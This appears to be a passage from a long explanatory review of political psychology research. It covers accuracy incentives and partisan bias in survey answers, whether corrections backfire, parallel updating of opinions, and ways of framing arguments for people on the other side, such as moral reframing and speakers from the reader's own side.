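People who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, compared with a control group that received no goal and heard of no endorsement. People with the accuracy goal held about the same opinions as the control group even when they knew where their party stood, so the endorsement seems to have lost its influence on them. Accountability alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups with a goal expected to justify something, and it mattered whether that was their party affiliation or an opinion.

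This result is hard to explain if people follow their party because they trust its judgement. If an endorsement is good evidence about an unfamiliar law, people who want the right answer should keep using it. However, they may have read the description of the law more closely and found that they no longer needed the endorsement.

### Personal stakes and divided parties

People usually think harder about a policy that affects them, so researchers can try to create an accuracy goal by making an issue personal. But personal stakes can also create a directional goal. Someone who would save a lot of money from a tax cut has a reason to find out what it would do and a reason to want it to pass. In Kunda's caffeine study, the women with the most at stake were the ones who doubted the evidence.

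Kevin Mullinix (2016) varied personal importance in an experiment on tax cuts and an education proposal called the Student Success Act by telling some participants that the proposal would affect them directly. He also varied whether participants heard that the parties were deeply divided over it. Participants rated their support from 0 to 10 and the strength of arguments on both sides from 1 to 7. Party endorsements, polarization and personal importance all affected both ratings. Pate and colleagues classify the personal importance treatment in this experiment as creating a directional goal, which shows that its effect on motives is uncertain.

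A 2013 experiment by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus tested how party polarization affects opinions on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who came to the United States as children. People's opinions and their ratings of arguments moved towards their party's position only when they had heard that the parties were polarized on the issue.

In both experiments, opinions and ratings of arguments changed together. Pate and colleagues report rank correlations between the two of 0.79 across versions of the 2013 experiment and 0.90 across versions of Mullinix's. In about 89% and 95% of pairs of versions, respectively, the version with higher average support was also the one in which the supporting arguments were rated better relative to the opposing ones. People may have changed their opinion because they found the arguments more convincing, or they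 may have adopted their party's position and then rated the arguments to match.

An appeal to civic duty gives people a reason to be accurate without giving them a stake in the result. Mullinix (2018) used such an appeal in survey experiments on tax and education policy. It sometimes led people to rely less on party endorsements and more on information about the policy.

### Whether experiments exaggerate the bias

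In *The Politics of Motivation* (2012), Druckman argued that Taber and Lodge's experiments were well designed but may greatly overstate how common directional reasoning is in politics. How people reason depends on their goals, and they may have less reason to be accurate in a laboratory than in some other situations, such as when they must explain themselves to friends who disagree.

Taber and Lodge's students were asked to be fair and expected to explain the controversy to others. Few people reading political news at home have either reason to be careful. Groenendyk and Krupnikov (2020) point out in *What Motivates Reasoning?* that people benefit from making good economic decisions for themselves, but have little incentive to judge political information carefully, because political decisions are made collectively.

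Groenendyk and Krupnikov argue that people adopt whatever goal a situation suggests. If politics feels like a debate, they try to win. In their experiments, people associated politics with conflict more than with deliberation. Merely labelling information "political" led people to argue against what they disagreed with, and their opinions moved further apart. The researchers found no motivated bias when the information didn't have that label. Reminding people of the value of open-mindedness made them more willing to accept information that contradicted their views.

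The label may also make people trust the information less, since they may reasonably expect a political message to be more one-sided than other messages. But if the label does create a wish to win, experiments on motivated reasoning may create some of the bias they measure by telling participants that the study is about politics. News programmes that present every issue as a contest between parties could have the same effect.

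### Paying people for correct answers

Unemployment in the United States fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, the last year of Ronald Reagan's presidency. In a 1988 national survey, over 80% of strong Republicans said that unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) points out that citizens probably need some sense of such facts to hold politicians accountable.

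In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether people would give less partisan answers if they had a reason to be accurate. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked people five questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of Americans without health insurance. They limited the time for each question so that people could not easily look up the answer. In 2004 they offered some people $1 for each correct answer. In 2008 they offered some people $2, and told others that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can".

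George W. Bush was president both times, so errors that made the economy look too good usually suited Republicans, and errors that made it look too bad suited Democrats. Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of errors that suited the person's own party minus the share that suited the other party. The table shows the 2008 results for people whose questions did not mention Bush.

| | No incentive | Appeal to be accurate | $2 per correct answer |
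|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that suited the person's own party | 38.3% | 34.9% | 34.1% |
| Correct answers | 33.2% | 33.5% | 35.7% |
| Errors that suited the other party | 28.4% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Bias, in percentage points | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The appeal cost nothing and reduced bias about as much as payment did. In the two surveys combined, payment reduced bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. These estimates are imprecise. Prior and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a change only in the expected direction. With the more usual two-sided tests, the combined effect of payment would still be statistically significant, but neither of the 2008 effects would be.

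In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) reported two similar experiments. According to Prior and colleagues, paying people for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. The gap shrank further when people were also paid for saying that they did not know. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the apparent disagreement about facts "may be more illusory than real".

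### Cheering for a party or thinking again

Payment might reduce the gap because people stop giving answers they know to be wrong. A Democrat who knew that unemployment had fallen under Reagan might have said otherwise to express disapproval of him. Researchers call this partisan cheerleading. Payment might also change how people work out an answer. Prior and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate and assumes it must be high because a Republican is president. With a stronger reason to be accurate, the same person might notice that this is a poor way to guess.

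After the accuracy appeal, people made fewer errors in their own party's favour and more in the other party's, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. This suggests that they did more than stop giving partisan answers they knew were wrong, since that alone should have raised the share of correct answers. They may have tried to correct for a bias in their guesses without knowing the answer, and sometimes overcorrected. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of a few points in correct answers, and payment did raise that share by 4.2 points in the two surveys combined.

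Paying people for correct answers may not stop all the cheering. Suppose a correct answer pays $1, and a partisan values giving the answer that suits their party at 20 cents. If they think this answer has a 20% chance of being correct and the unwelcome one an 80% chance, cheering is worth 40 cents to them and honesty 80 cents, so they answer honestly. If they think the chances are 45% and 55%, cheering is worth 65 cents and honesty 55 cents, so they give the answer that suits their party even though they think it is probably wrong.

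If "don't know" pays 70 cents, the second person will choose it, while the first will still give the honest answer. Paying for "don't know" can therefore remove cheering that paying for correct answers does not. In Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?*, John Bullock says that with even slight encouragement to say "I don't know", "the partisan gap collapses".

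But a smaller gap does not always mean that fewer people sincerely disagree. Someone who sincerely thinks their party's answer is 60% likely to be correct would also take 70 cents for "don't know" over a 60% chance of a dollar. Their belief has not changed, but it no longer appears in the survey. Payment may also lead someone who distrusts official unemployment figures to give the official figure without believing it.

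A 2020 study in the *American Journal of Political Science* reached a different conclusion from Bullock and colleagues. It found that partisan disagreements about facts mostly reflect genuine differences in belief, according to Dolan's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020). Both conclusions may be partly right, since paying for correct answers left roughly half of the partisan gap in place in the 2015 experiments. Thaler also paid people for accurate answers in his experiment on news sources, and they still trusted welcome messages more than unwelcome ones.

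We can learn little from these experiments about how people rate political arguments, because researchers have no correct rating to pay people for giving. Some of Taber and Lodge's students may have given the other side's arguments low scores to show loyalty. A wish to show loyalty is less likely to explain why they spent several extra seconds reading those arguments, because reading slowly would not show it.

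### Accuracy and slant in judging headlines

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge correctly whether political news headlines were true. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, payment improved accuracy and reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly by making people more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. Paying people to identify headlines that their political allies would like reduced accuracy.

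In *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, Martel, Allen and colleagues cite this study as evidence that accuracy and partisan goals conflict, but suggest that the two may operate independently. They asked 2,380 Americans to flag false headlines. People with stronger political motivations were more likely to flag headlines that suited the other side, yet they were at least as good as others at telling true headlines from false ones. An accuracy goal could therefore make people better at detecting falsehoods without making them less partisan.

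Suppose payment raises the sensitivity of the invented reader in the signal detection example from 1.09 to 2 and leaves both acceptance thresholds unchanged. This change could look like a fall in bias.

| Statements | Accepted before payment | Accepted after payment |
|---|---|---|
| True, congruent | 80% | 90% |
| True, incongruent | 60% | 76% |
| False, congruent | 40% | 24% |
| False, incongruent | 20% | 10% |

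The gap in belief between congruent and incongruent statements falls from 20 points to 14, a reduction of 30%, although the reader's political slant has not changed. Better judgement alone could therefore account for the size of the reduction that Rathje and colleagues found, but it explains the pattern less well. In the table, belief in false congruent statements falls by as much as belief in true incongruent ones rises, whereas in the real experiments belief changed mostly for true headlines from the other side. This suggests that people also became less reluctant to accept unwelcome news.

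### Warning people about party cues

People who want to be accurate cannot correct a bias they do not know they have. Ferrari (2025), in *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, tested whether a warning would help. The experiment was a registered report, meaning reviewers assessed the plan before the researcher collected the data. In it, 798 American adults answered questions about eight policies, from health care and the minimum wage to little-known budget reforms. Some people learned which party supported each policy, and some also read a short warning that parties sometimes support policies their own voters would reject after more careful thought, and that relying too heavily on endorsements can be misleading.

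Party cues made people more likely to support a policy, and on some of the less familiar policies the cues reversed which party's supporters were more in favour. The warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans by 13.8 percentage points. The corresponding reduction among Democrats was 6 points, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. In some other conditions the warning made no significant difference.

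The warning may have worked by changing people's beliefs about endorsements rather than their goals. People who read it became less confident that they could tell what a policy was about from which party supported it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that a policy is good, and thinks their party is three times as likely to endorse a good policy as a bad one. Their party's endorsement raises their confidence to 75%. If the warning persuades them that their party is only twice as likely to endorse a good policy, the endorsement raises their confidence to 67% instead. They have responded to new information about endorsements, and may have wanted to be accurate all along.

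A smaller party effect is also not necessarily an improvement. If a party usually supports policies that its voters would like after studying them, those who ignore its endorsements will make more mistakes. Ferrari's experiment measured how much people followed their party, not whether they supported policies that better matched their own values.

A 2015 experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, which Pate and colleagues also summarize, has the same problem. People read about fracking or carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes of carbon with possible uses in energy. Scientific information increased support for these technologies, while a message that politicized the science reduced it. Corrections, accuracy prompts and warnings about politicization all raised support again. Bolsen and Druckman measured success by the share of people who rated their support at least 5 out of 7. That share can rise even if Democrats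 and Republicans remain as far apart as before.

### Whether an accuracy goal can increase bias

None of these studies reports that a push for accuracy made people more biased. It helped most when people had better information to rely on than their party. In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, people who knew more about politics gave more biased answers when they had no incentive to be accurate, but this relationship disappeared when they had one. People who knew little were about as biased with an incentive as without one, probably because they had no better information to use.

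This result also suggests another reason knowledgeable people often seem more biased. They may be more eager to give answers that favour their party when they have no incentive to be accurate. Their apparent bias would then be poor evidence for Kunda's idea that people with more material for justifications are better at deceiving themselves.

Kunda had called for experiments that vary accuracy and directional goals together, and Prior and colleagues came close. Half of their 2008 questionnaires mentioned President Bush in the questions, which gave people a stronger reason to defend or attack his record. The accuracy incentives lowered the log odds of a more congenial answer by 0.15 among people who saw no mention of Bush, but by only 0.07 among people who saw his name. Kunda conjectured that incentives would increase bias when the directional goal is strong enough, so they should have raised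 the log odds in the second group. The estimate is still a reduction, but its margin of error is about 0.14, so a small increase in bias remains possible.

These questions also tested her conjecture only weakly, because a question about the unemployment rate gives people little to argue with. The closest support for the conjecture comes from Tetlock's participants who had already taken a side. They defended that side when they were held accountable, but they may have had goals other than accuracy.

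A better test would use people with strong opinions and full arguments on both sides. Taber and Lodge's rating task would work if researchers asked only half of the students to be fair. If Kunda's conjecture is right, the students asked to be fair would show a larger gap between their ratings of the two sides than the other students would.

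## How opposing arguments change people's opinions

A student who gives an argument for gun control a low score may still favour gun control slightly more after reading it. In the permit law example, the opponent marked the study down but still moved from 20% to 27%. They would have stayed at 20% if they had dismissed the study completely, and fallen below 20% if reading it had made them doubt the law more. Researchers call such a fall backlash or backfire.

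An opposing argument could strengthen the opinion it challenges. Someone who opposes a law and sets out to refute a study supporting it may think of new objections to the law. They may also reason that if this is the best evidence the law's supporters have, the case for it must be poor. Kunda's view that people need a justification for what they believe is consistent with opinions weakening, staying the same or strengthening, depending on how good a justification people can find.

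### The 1979 death penalty experiment

The best-known evidence for backlash comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment on capital punishment. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one on each side of the deterrence question. For each study, the students first saw only the result and rated how far it had changed their attitude, on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's methods, along with criticisms and replies, and rated the change again.

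The table shows the average changes they reported, which Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* Positive numbers mean more support for the death penalty.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study that found deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Result of the study that found none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Full details of the study that found deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
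| Full details of the study that found none | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Both studies together, with full details | 1.5 | −1.7 |

Kunda noted that both groups at first reported moving towards each study's conclusion. After reading the details, though, supporters said that both studies had made them more supportive, and opponents said that both had made them less supportive.

The main weakness is that the students judged for themselves how their opinions had changed, and Taber and Lodge considered such self-reports poor evidence. A supporter who has just criticised one study and praised the other may say "more in favour" simply to show which side they are on.

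Later researchers therefore measured attitudes before and after people read the evidence. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues. People judged the essays in a biased way, and this bias correlated with the attitude change they reported. The changes they reported on capital punishment again showed polarization. But according to Guess and Coppock, neither this replication nor any other found polarization when researchers compared people's positions before and after reading.

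Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who moved from a neutral position to a moderate one. Only the first change is polarization, and they found that it happens after people read mixed evidence, but not often. A few people can become more extreme without the average changing.

Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle when people are asked again, which could hide a small amount of polarization in these studies. Comparing groups that read different evidence avoids this problem, because the same shift affects every group.

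### Experiments that varied the evidence

Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty experiment online with 686 people, nearly all of them clear supporters or opponents. Everyone read two reports, and the researchers randomly varied whether each found that the death penalty reduced crime, increased it or had no clear effect.

The 1979 results held for the 118 people who, like the Stanford students, read one report on each side. Supporters of the death penalty said they had moved 2.6 points towards it, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away from it. Both groups also rated the report they agreed with as better conducted and more convincing. The original finding is therefore reliable, but it does not show how the evidence affected people's opinions.

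The next table compares people who read two reports favourable to the death penalty with people who read two unfavourable ones. It uses seven-point scales, and the figures for support include the corrections in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*.

| Effect of favourable rather than unfavourable reports | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime | 1.0 | 1.0 |
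| Support for the death penalty | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Both groups changed their beliefs about crime by the same amount, in the direction of the evidence. Opponents' support for the death penalty hardly changed, and the small change could be due to chance. This need not be a sign of bias, because someone who thinks executions are wrong in principle can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them.

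Guess and Coppock found the same pattern when they used people's own reports of how their opinions had changed. They therefore think the lack of a comparison group was a bigger flaw in the 1979 study than its use of self-reports. If supporters tend to say they have become more supportive whatever they read, this tendency appears in every group and cancels out when the groups are compared.

In a second experiment, 1,169 people watched either two videos about the minimum wage or two unrelated ones. Supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it wanted a minimum wage $3.10 lower than supporters who saw two in favour. Among opponents, the difference was $1.30. But the two sides moved by similar amounts when people rated their support for a rise on a seven-point scale, where the differences were 0.8 points for supporters and 0.9 for opponents.

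One result of this experiment could point to polarization. Opinions were more spread out among people who saw one pair of opposing videos than among people who saw the unrelated ones. Guess and Coppock note that this could happen if some people moved away from the evidence, but also if everyone moved towards it, some further than others.

The third experiment took place in June 2016, within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. In a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans, some people saw graphs suggesting that strict gun laws are associated with less gun crime, some saw graphs suggesting that they are associated with more, and some saw no graphs. The graphs linking strict laws to more crime reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 percentage points among people who had favoured them. Otherwise opinions barely moved, perhaps because people had just heard so much about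 the subject.

Across the three experiments, Guess and Coppock estimated 24 average effects for supporters and opponents, and 23 were in the direction of the evidence. Only 11 were statistically significant, and the 24 are not independent tests because many came from the same people answering related questions. The few signs of backlash did not fit the theory. On one measure, evidence against gun laws seemed to increase support for them, but only among people who considered the issue unimportant, and with so many comparisons this could easily be a chance result.

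Averages can also hide backlash. If 80% of people move two points towards an argument and 20% move three points away, the average change is one point towards it. The experiments show that backlash is not the usual response on either side, but some people may still respond that way.

### Corrections that backfire

The idea of backlash became widely known through research on false beliefs. In *When Corrections Fail* (2008; journal version 2010), Nyhan and Reifler gave students mock news articles containing a misleading claim by a politician. Some versions also included a correction.

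In the first experiment, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. The correction described an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had hidden or destroyed such weapons just before American forces arrived. Nyhan and Reifler estimated that the correction raised the share of conservatives who "somewhat agreed" from 30% to 52%. Only about a quarter of the students were right of centre, so this estimate comes from roughly 30 people.

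The wording of the statement also matters, because people could agree with it more after accepting part of the correction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the weapons are still in Iraq, a 30% chance that Iraq got rid of them just in time and a 30% chance that it never had them. A report that searchers found nothing rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two with a 50% chance each. The reader's confidence that Iraq hid or destroyed its weapons has risen from 30% to 50%, but their confidence that it had any has fallen from 70% to 50%.

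When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment with a simpler statement, the correction worked on conservatives in general. It still seemed to backfire among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight of the students who gave that answer were right of centre. A correction about tax cuts did backfire among conservatives. One about stem cell research convinced moderates and conservatives but not liberals.

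Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on many more issues. In an early version of their work, reported by Poynter (2016), 8,100 people read corrections on 36 topics, and only the one about Iraq's weapons backfired. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and concluded that none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

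*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) also cites a later study by Nyhan himself, written with colleagues in 2019, among the evidence that backlash is not the norm. There may still be exceptions. Guess and Coppock mention a correction of a vaccine myth that made people who were wary of vaccines less willing to get one, and Nyhan and Reifler found the same result again in 2015.

### Parallel updating

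Coppock argues that people on both sides usually move in the direction of the evidence by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. He applies this idea, called parallel updating, to facts and arguments but not to party cues, which can push supporters of different parties in opposite directions.

In one of Coppock's experiments, people read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul that argued for a flat income tax. In an online sample, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among people who worked in or around government, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock describes these changes as similar, and neither party moved away from the article's position. But in the online sample Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Readers who disagreed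 with the article may have given it less weight, as the prior attitude effect would suggest, without ignoring it.

This experiment was part of a larger project on five newspaper articles. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby found that the articles moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale and that the effects lasted at least a month. They found little evidence that the effects differed by party.

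Coppock estimates that an article, video or research summary usually shifts opinions by about 5 percentage points, and that a third to a half of this effect remains after ten days. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect did not shrink further after day ten. *Dynamic Persuasion* likewise finds that a single short article or video clip from partisan media can affect opinions for up to a week.

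Two sides can change their beliefs by the same amount even if one of them discounts the evidence. In the permit law example, a fair reading of the study raised the supporter's belief by 12 points and the opponent's by 23. If the opponent's belief also rises only 12 points, to 32%, they have treated the study as weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 instead of 3. This calculation cannot show how much bias there was in Coppock's experiments, because answers on a survey scale are not probabilities, but parallel updating is compatible with some bias.

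Coppock also sees parallel movement in opinion polls. Between 2001 and 2017, support for same-sex marriage rose in all 19 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, by about 2.1 percentage points a year among Democrats and 1.2 among Republicans. The gap between the parties widened in percentage points, but Republican support started lower and grew by a larger proportion. But on abortion, Coppock notes that the parties have moved apart since the 1980s. This could be because people were persuaded in opposite directions, or because they changed party to match their views.

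### How people can dislike an argument and still be moved

Taber and Lodge's ratings are compatible with Coppock's results because the ratings measure how convincing people find an argument, while Coppock's results measure how much it changes their opinions. In the death penalty replication, opponents who read one report on each side found the report favouring the death penalty unconvincing, rating it −1.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for the unfavourable one. Yet across the whole experiment, favourable reports increased opponents' belief that the death penalty reduces crime at least as much as they increased supporters' belief.

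Ordinary reasoning can produce this combination, as when a reader of the website that praised the permit law came to trust the website less but believe in the law more. Coppock gives the more familiar example of a holiday dinner where an uncle argues for tougher border controls. A liberal relative may leave furious with him but slightly more in favour of spending on border security, though the relative would probably say that the argument had failed.

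Parallel updating is harder to reconcile with the polarization that Taber and Lodge reported. Coppock attributes that polarization to students choosing what to read on the study's information board, mostly from their own side. Their opinions could have moved apart even if they judged every argument fairly, like those of the partisans who each heard five reports favouring their own side.

This explanation doesn't cover the rating task, in which everyone read the same eight arguments. Coppock's other objection, which applies to both tasks, is that no group of students answered the attitude questions twice without reading the arguments. Answering a question a second time can change people's answers, so the arguments did not necessarily cause the difference between the two answers.

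### Bad news about a favoured candidate

Some researchers think that people resist unwelcome information at first but give way once they have seen enough of it. In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) tested this idea with voters in a simulated election campaign. They expected that voters who learned one or two bad things about a candidate they liked would defend their choice by recalling the candidate's good points, and might end up liking the candidate more. They expected the same voters to become anxious, pay closer attention and begin to lower their opinion as the bad news accumulated.

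Redlawsk and colleagues concluded that such a tipping point exists and that people's anxiety rises as they approach it. If they are right, a little bad news could help a candidate among their supporters.

The researchers randomly varied how much unwelcome information was available, but people chose which items to read. Those who read a lot of bad news may have differed from those who read little, for example by already being less attached to the candidate. Coppock therefore prefers to compare people by the amount the researchers assigned them. In that comparison, small amounts of bad news had no detectable effect and larger amounts lowered people's opinion of the candidate.

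Coppock thinks this is simpler to explain without a tipping point. Suppose each piece of bad news lowers a candidate's rating by one point, and the experiment can reliably detect only changes of four points or more. The first three pieces will seem to have no effect, and the rating will seem to start falling only with the fourth, although every piece lowered it by the same amount. This does not rule out a tipping point, since a small rise in the candidate's rating would also have been hard to detect.

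### Hostile arguments on the issues people care about most

Most of these experiments used issues that the researchers had chosen, so many participants may not have cared much about them. In the experiments described in *Confronting Core Issues*, participants named the issue that mattered most to them and gave their position on it. The researchers then used GPT-3, an AI language model, to write arguments against each person's position. According to the paper, even on these issues, people's attitudes became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic.

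This fits Kim's finding that partisans dismissed unwelcome evidence more when they were in an adversarial frame of mind. People may have been responding to the insult rather than to the argument. As in Kim's experiments, they may have wanted to defend their side or trusted the source less. Guess and Coppock had suspected that backlash was most likely where the two sides routinely insult each other. Their own experiments used sober reports and videos, and did not reproduce those conditions.

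## Ways of presenting an argument to people who lean the other way

Suppose an environmental group wants conservatives to support a carbon tax. It argues that charging companies for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit would make polluting fuels more expensive, so people would burn less of them, and each household and business could find its own cheapest way to cut back. It also cites a study in which emissions fell faster in places with such a tax than in similar places without one. A conservative reader may expect the tax to raise bills and achieve nothing, distrust environmental groups, or have friends who would think less of anyone who supported the tax.

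Researchers have tested several ways of reaching such a reader. The table shows what each would change in this argument.

| Method | What researchers hope to affect | What would change | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker from the reader's own side | Trust in the source, and the sense that an opponent is attacking | A conservative economist makes the argument | The reasoning and the study |
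| Moral reframing | The fit between the conclusion and the reader's values | The argument opens with loyalty to the country and keeping its land clean | The speaker and the study |
| Self-affirmation | The need to defend one's self-image | Before reading, the reader writes about something they value, such as being a good parent | The whole argument and its source |
| Explaining the policy | Overconfidence about how the policy works | Before reading, the reader explains step by step how the tax would affect emissions | The whole argument and its source |
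| Non-judgmental conversation | Defensiveness | A canvasser asks about the reader's fuel bills, listens, and tells a story of their own | The policy (the study may never come up) |
| Conversation with counter-evidence | The reader's specific objections | The reader says that factories would move abroad, and the reply gives evidence about that | The policy and the reader's values |

Some of these changes could help the reader weigh the evidence, while others may only make the conclusion more welcome. One way to tell them apart is to consider a badly flawed study. A reader who weighs evidence well should find it less convincing, but a patriotic opening would help it as much as it would help a sound study. In signal detection terms, the opening would lower the reader's threshold for accepting a claim without improving their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell sound studies from flawed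 ones. This could still bring them closer to the truth if they had been rejecting nearly everything environmentalists told them, but it would also make them easier to mislead.

The reader also has to decide whether to support the tax, which depends on values as well as facts. Someone who wants their country to import less oil has a reason to support a tax that would achieve this, but not to think that the tax would reduce emissions.

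### A speaker from the reader's own side

A speaker's politics can affect how strongly their support for a policy counts as evidence that it would work. Suppose a conservative reader thinks a proposed tax has a 20% chance of working. They expect an environmental group to support it 90% of the time if it would work and 80% of the time if it wouldn't. The group's support has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it raises the reader's belief only to 22%. They expect a conservative economist to support the tax 30% of the time if it would work and 10% of the time if it wouldn't. The economist's support has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the reader's belief to 43%. Even a reader who only wants the truth should learn more from the economist. But a reader who worries about what their friends think might accept the same claim because a fellow conservative has made it safe to believe.

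Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested the motivational explanation that people resist an opponent's message because it feels like an attack on who they are, and resist less if they feel at one with the speaker. They measured this feeling of oneness by asking people how readily they would say "we" about themselves and the source, and by having them choose between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. The message argued for a meat tax to reduce livestock emissions, a policy most conservatives could be expected to dislike.

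In the first study, 651 Americans read the same message from a conservative, liberal or bipartisan organisation. Overall, sharing the organisation's politics did not make people more willing to promote the tax to others. The second study measured the attitudes of 855 Democrats and Republicans to the tax, using a conservative radio host, a liberal professor and the chief executive of an agricultural company as sources. The professor changed strong Democrats' attitudes more than the other sources did, and strong Republicans' attitudes less, but this effect was small (standardised coefficient 0.10). The coefficient for the radio host was 0.01, so a conservative source had no detectable advantage with Republicans.

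People who felt more at one with the source did change more, with a correlation of 0.36 in both studies. But Carpenter and Cruz measured the feeling after people had read the message, so being persuaded may have made people feel closer to the source. In the second study, the feeling also correlated at 0.38 with people's attitudes to the meat tax two weeks earlier, before they had heard of the source. Some people may have felt close to whoever argued for a tax they already liked.

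Republicans felt no closer to the radio host than Democrats did, and if anything less close. A conservative who calls for a tax on meat may no longer seem to Republicans like one of their own, and a conservative economist who supports a carbon tax could have the same problem. The endorsement that would be the strongest evidence may therefore also make the speaker lose standing with the audience. Carpenter and Cruz suggest that conservative sources might do better with a more moderate policy.

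Conservative speakers had more success when they explained climate change without asking for a new tax. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran online advertisements for a month in two competitive congressional districts in Missouri and Georgia, using videos of speakers likely to appeal to conservatives (Scimex, *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*). They compared a total of 1,600 surveys from before and after the campaign. According to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021), Republicans' understanding of the dangers rose by several percentage points, and many came to accept that human activity was causing climate change.

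The researchers matched both the speakers and the messages to the audience, so this result does not show which of the two mattered. In a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource, they also caution that changing basic beliefs about the climate does not always change support for policies.

### The reader's own moral values

Moral reframing means arguing for a policy from values that the audience holds. Researchers who use it usually start from the finding that liberals care most about preventing harm and treating people fairly, while conservatives also care a lot about loyalty, authority and purity. Feinberg and Willer (2015) found that people rarely adapt their arguments this way. When they asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, only 9% appealed to one of the more conservative values, and 34% contradicted one. Among conservatives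 who wrote to persuade liberals that English should be the official language, 8% appealed to a more liberal value.

The two researchers then tested whether reframed arguments work. In their most informative study on conservatives, 261 people each read one of three articles. One described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans, one was about equal rights, and one was about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the patriotic article supported same-sex marriage 0.52 points more, on a five-point scale, than those who read about skiing. The equal rights article had no detectable effect on conservatives. Without the skiing article for comparison, the patriotic article might have looked effective only because the equal rights article had reduced conservatives' support.

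The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.02. It also applies to people who were only mildly conservative. Feinberg and Willer calculated it for someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, but the sample leaned left, so such a person scored about 5 on a seven-point scale on which 4 was moderate. It is weaker evidence about the firm opponents whom an advocate may most want to reach.

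In another of their studies, liberals rated an article in favour of military spending 0.93 points more persuasive, on a five-point scale, when it said the armed forces help disadvantaged people escape poverty than when it said they unite the nation. Their support for the spending was also 0.52 points higher. Reframing can therefore improve people's ratings of an incongruent argument as well as their opinion of the policy. But the article about poverty also gave liberals a new reason to support the spending, and they may have been right to find that reason more relevant. Reframing can be more ethically doubtful in other cases, such as an article in favour of universal health care that appealed to purity by saying that uninsured people mean more unclean and diseased Americans.

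Later researchers have questioned whether conservatives need special arguments. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, measured the opinions of 375 Americans on nine moral issues twice, about a week apart. Before answering the second time, some people read short arguments based on care and fairness, some read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and some read none. Compared with those who read none, conservatives moved 9 points on a 200-point scale after the care and fairness arguments, and 8 points after the loyalty, authority and purity arguments. Liberals also moved 9 points after the care and fairness arguments, but did not respond detectably to the others. These results suggest that an advocate for a carbon tax could persuade conservatives about as well by describing the people whom climate change harms as by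 appealing to patriotism.

Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) explain in *Red, blue, and morally alike* why guessing at people's values can go wrong. In three experiments with 3,455 people, most liberals and most conservatives put care and compassion first. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and support for policies across the political spectrum, but messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives. In *Green and Good?* (2024), which tested 715 Americans, matching brought no benefit, but people thought mismatched climate messages were less effective.

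An argument that appeals to a value people hold can still fail if they doubt its factual premise. In *Moral reframing of messages about mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers showed videos to 597 American conservatives. A video about loyalty to America reduced their opposition to masks, compared with an unrelated video, and the difference was still there a week later. A video about liberty had no detectable effect, although many conservatives had said that masks were a matter of personal choice. It argued that masks would protect freedom by preventing lockdowns, which is convincing only to someone who already thinks masks work. Telling conservatives that a carbon tax protects the nation's land has the same weakness if they expect the tax to achieve nothing.

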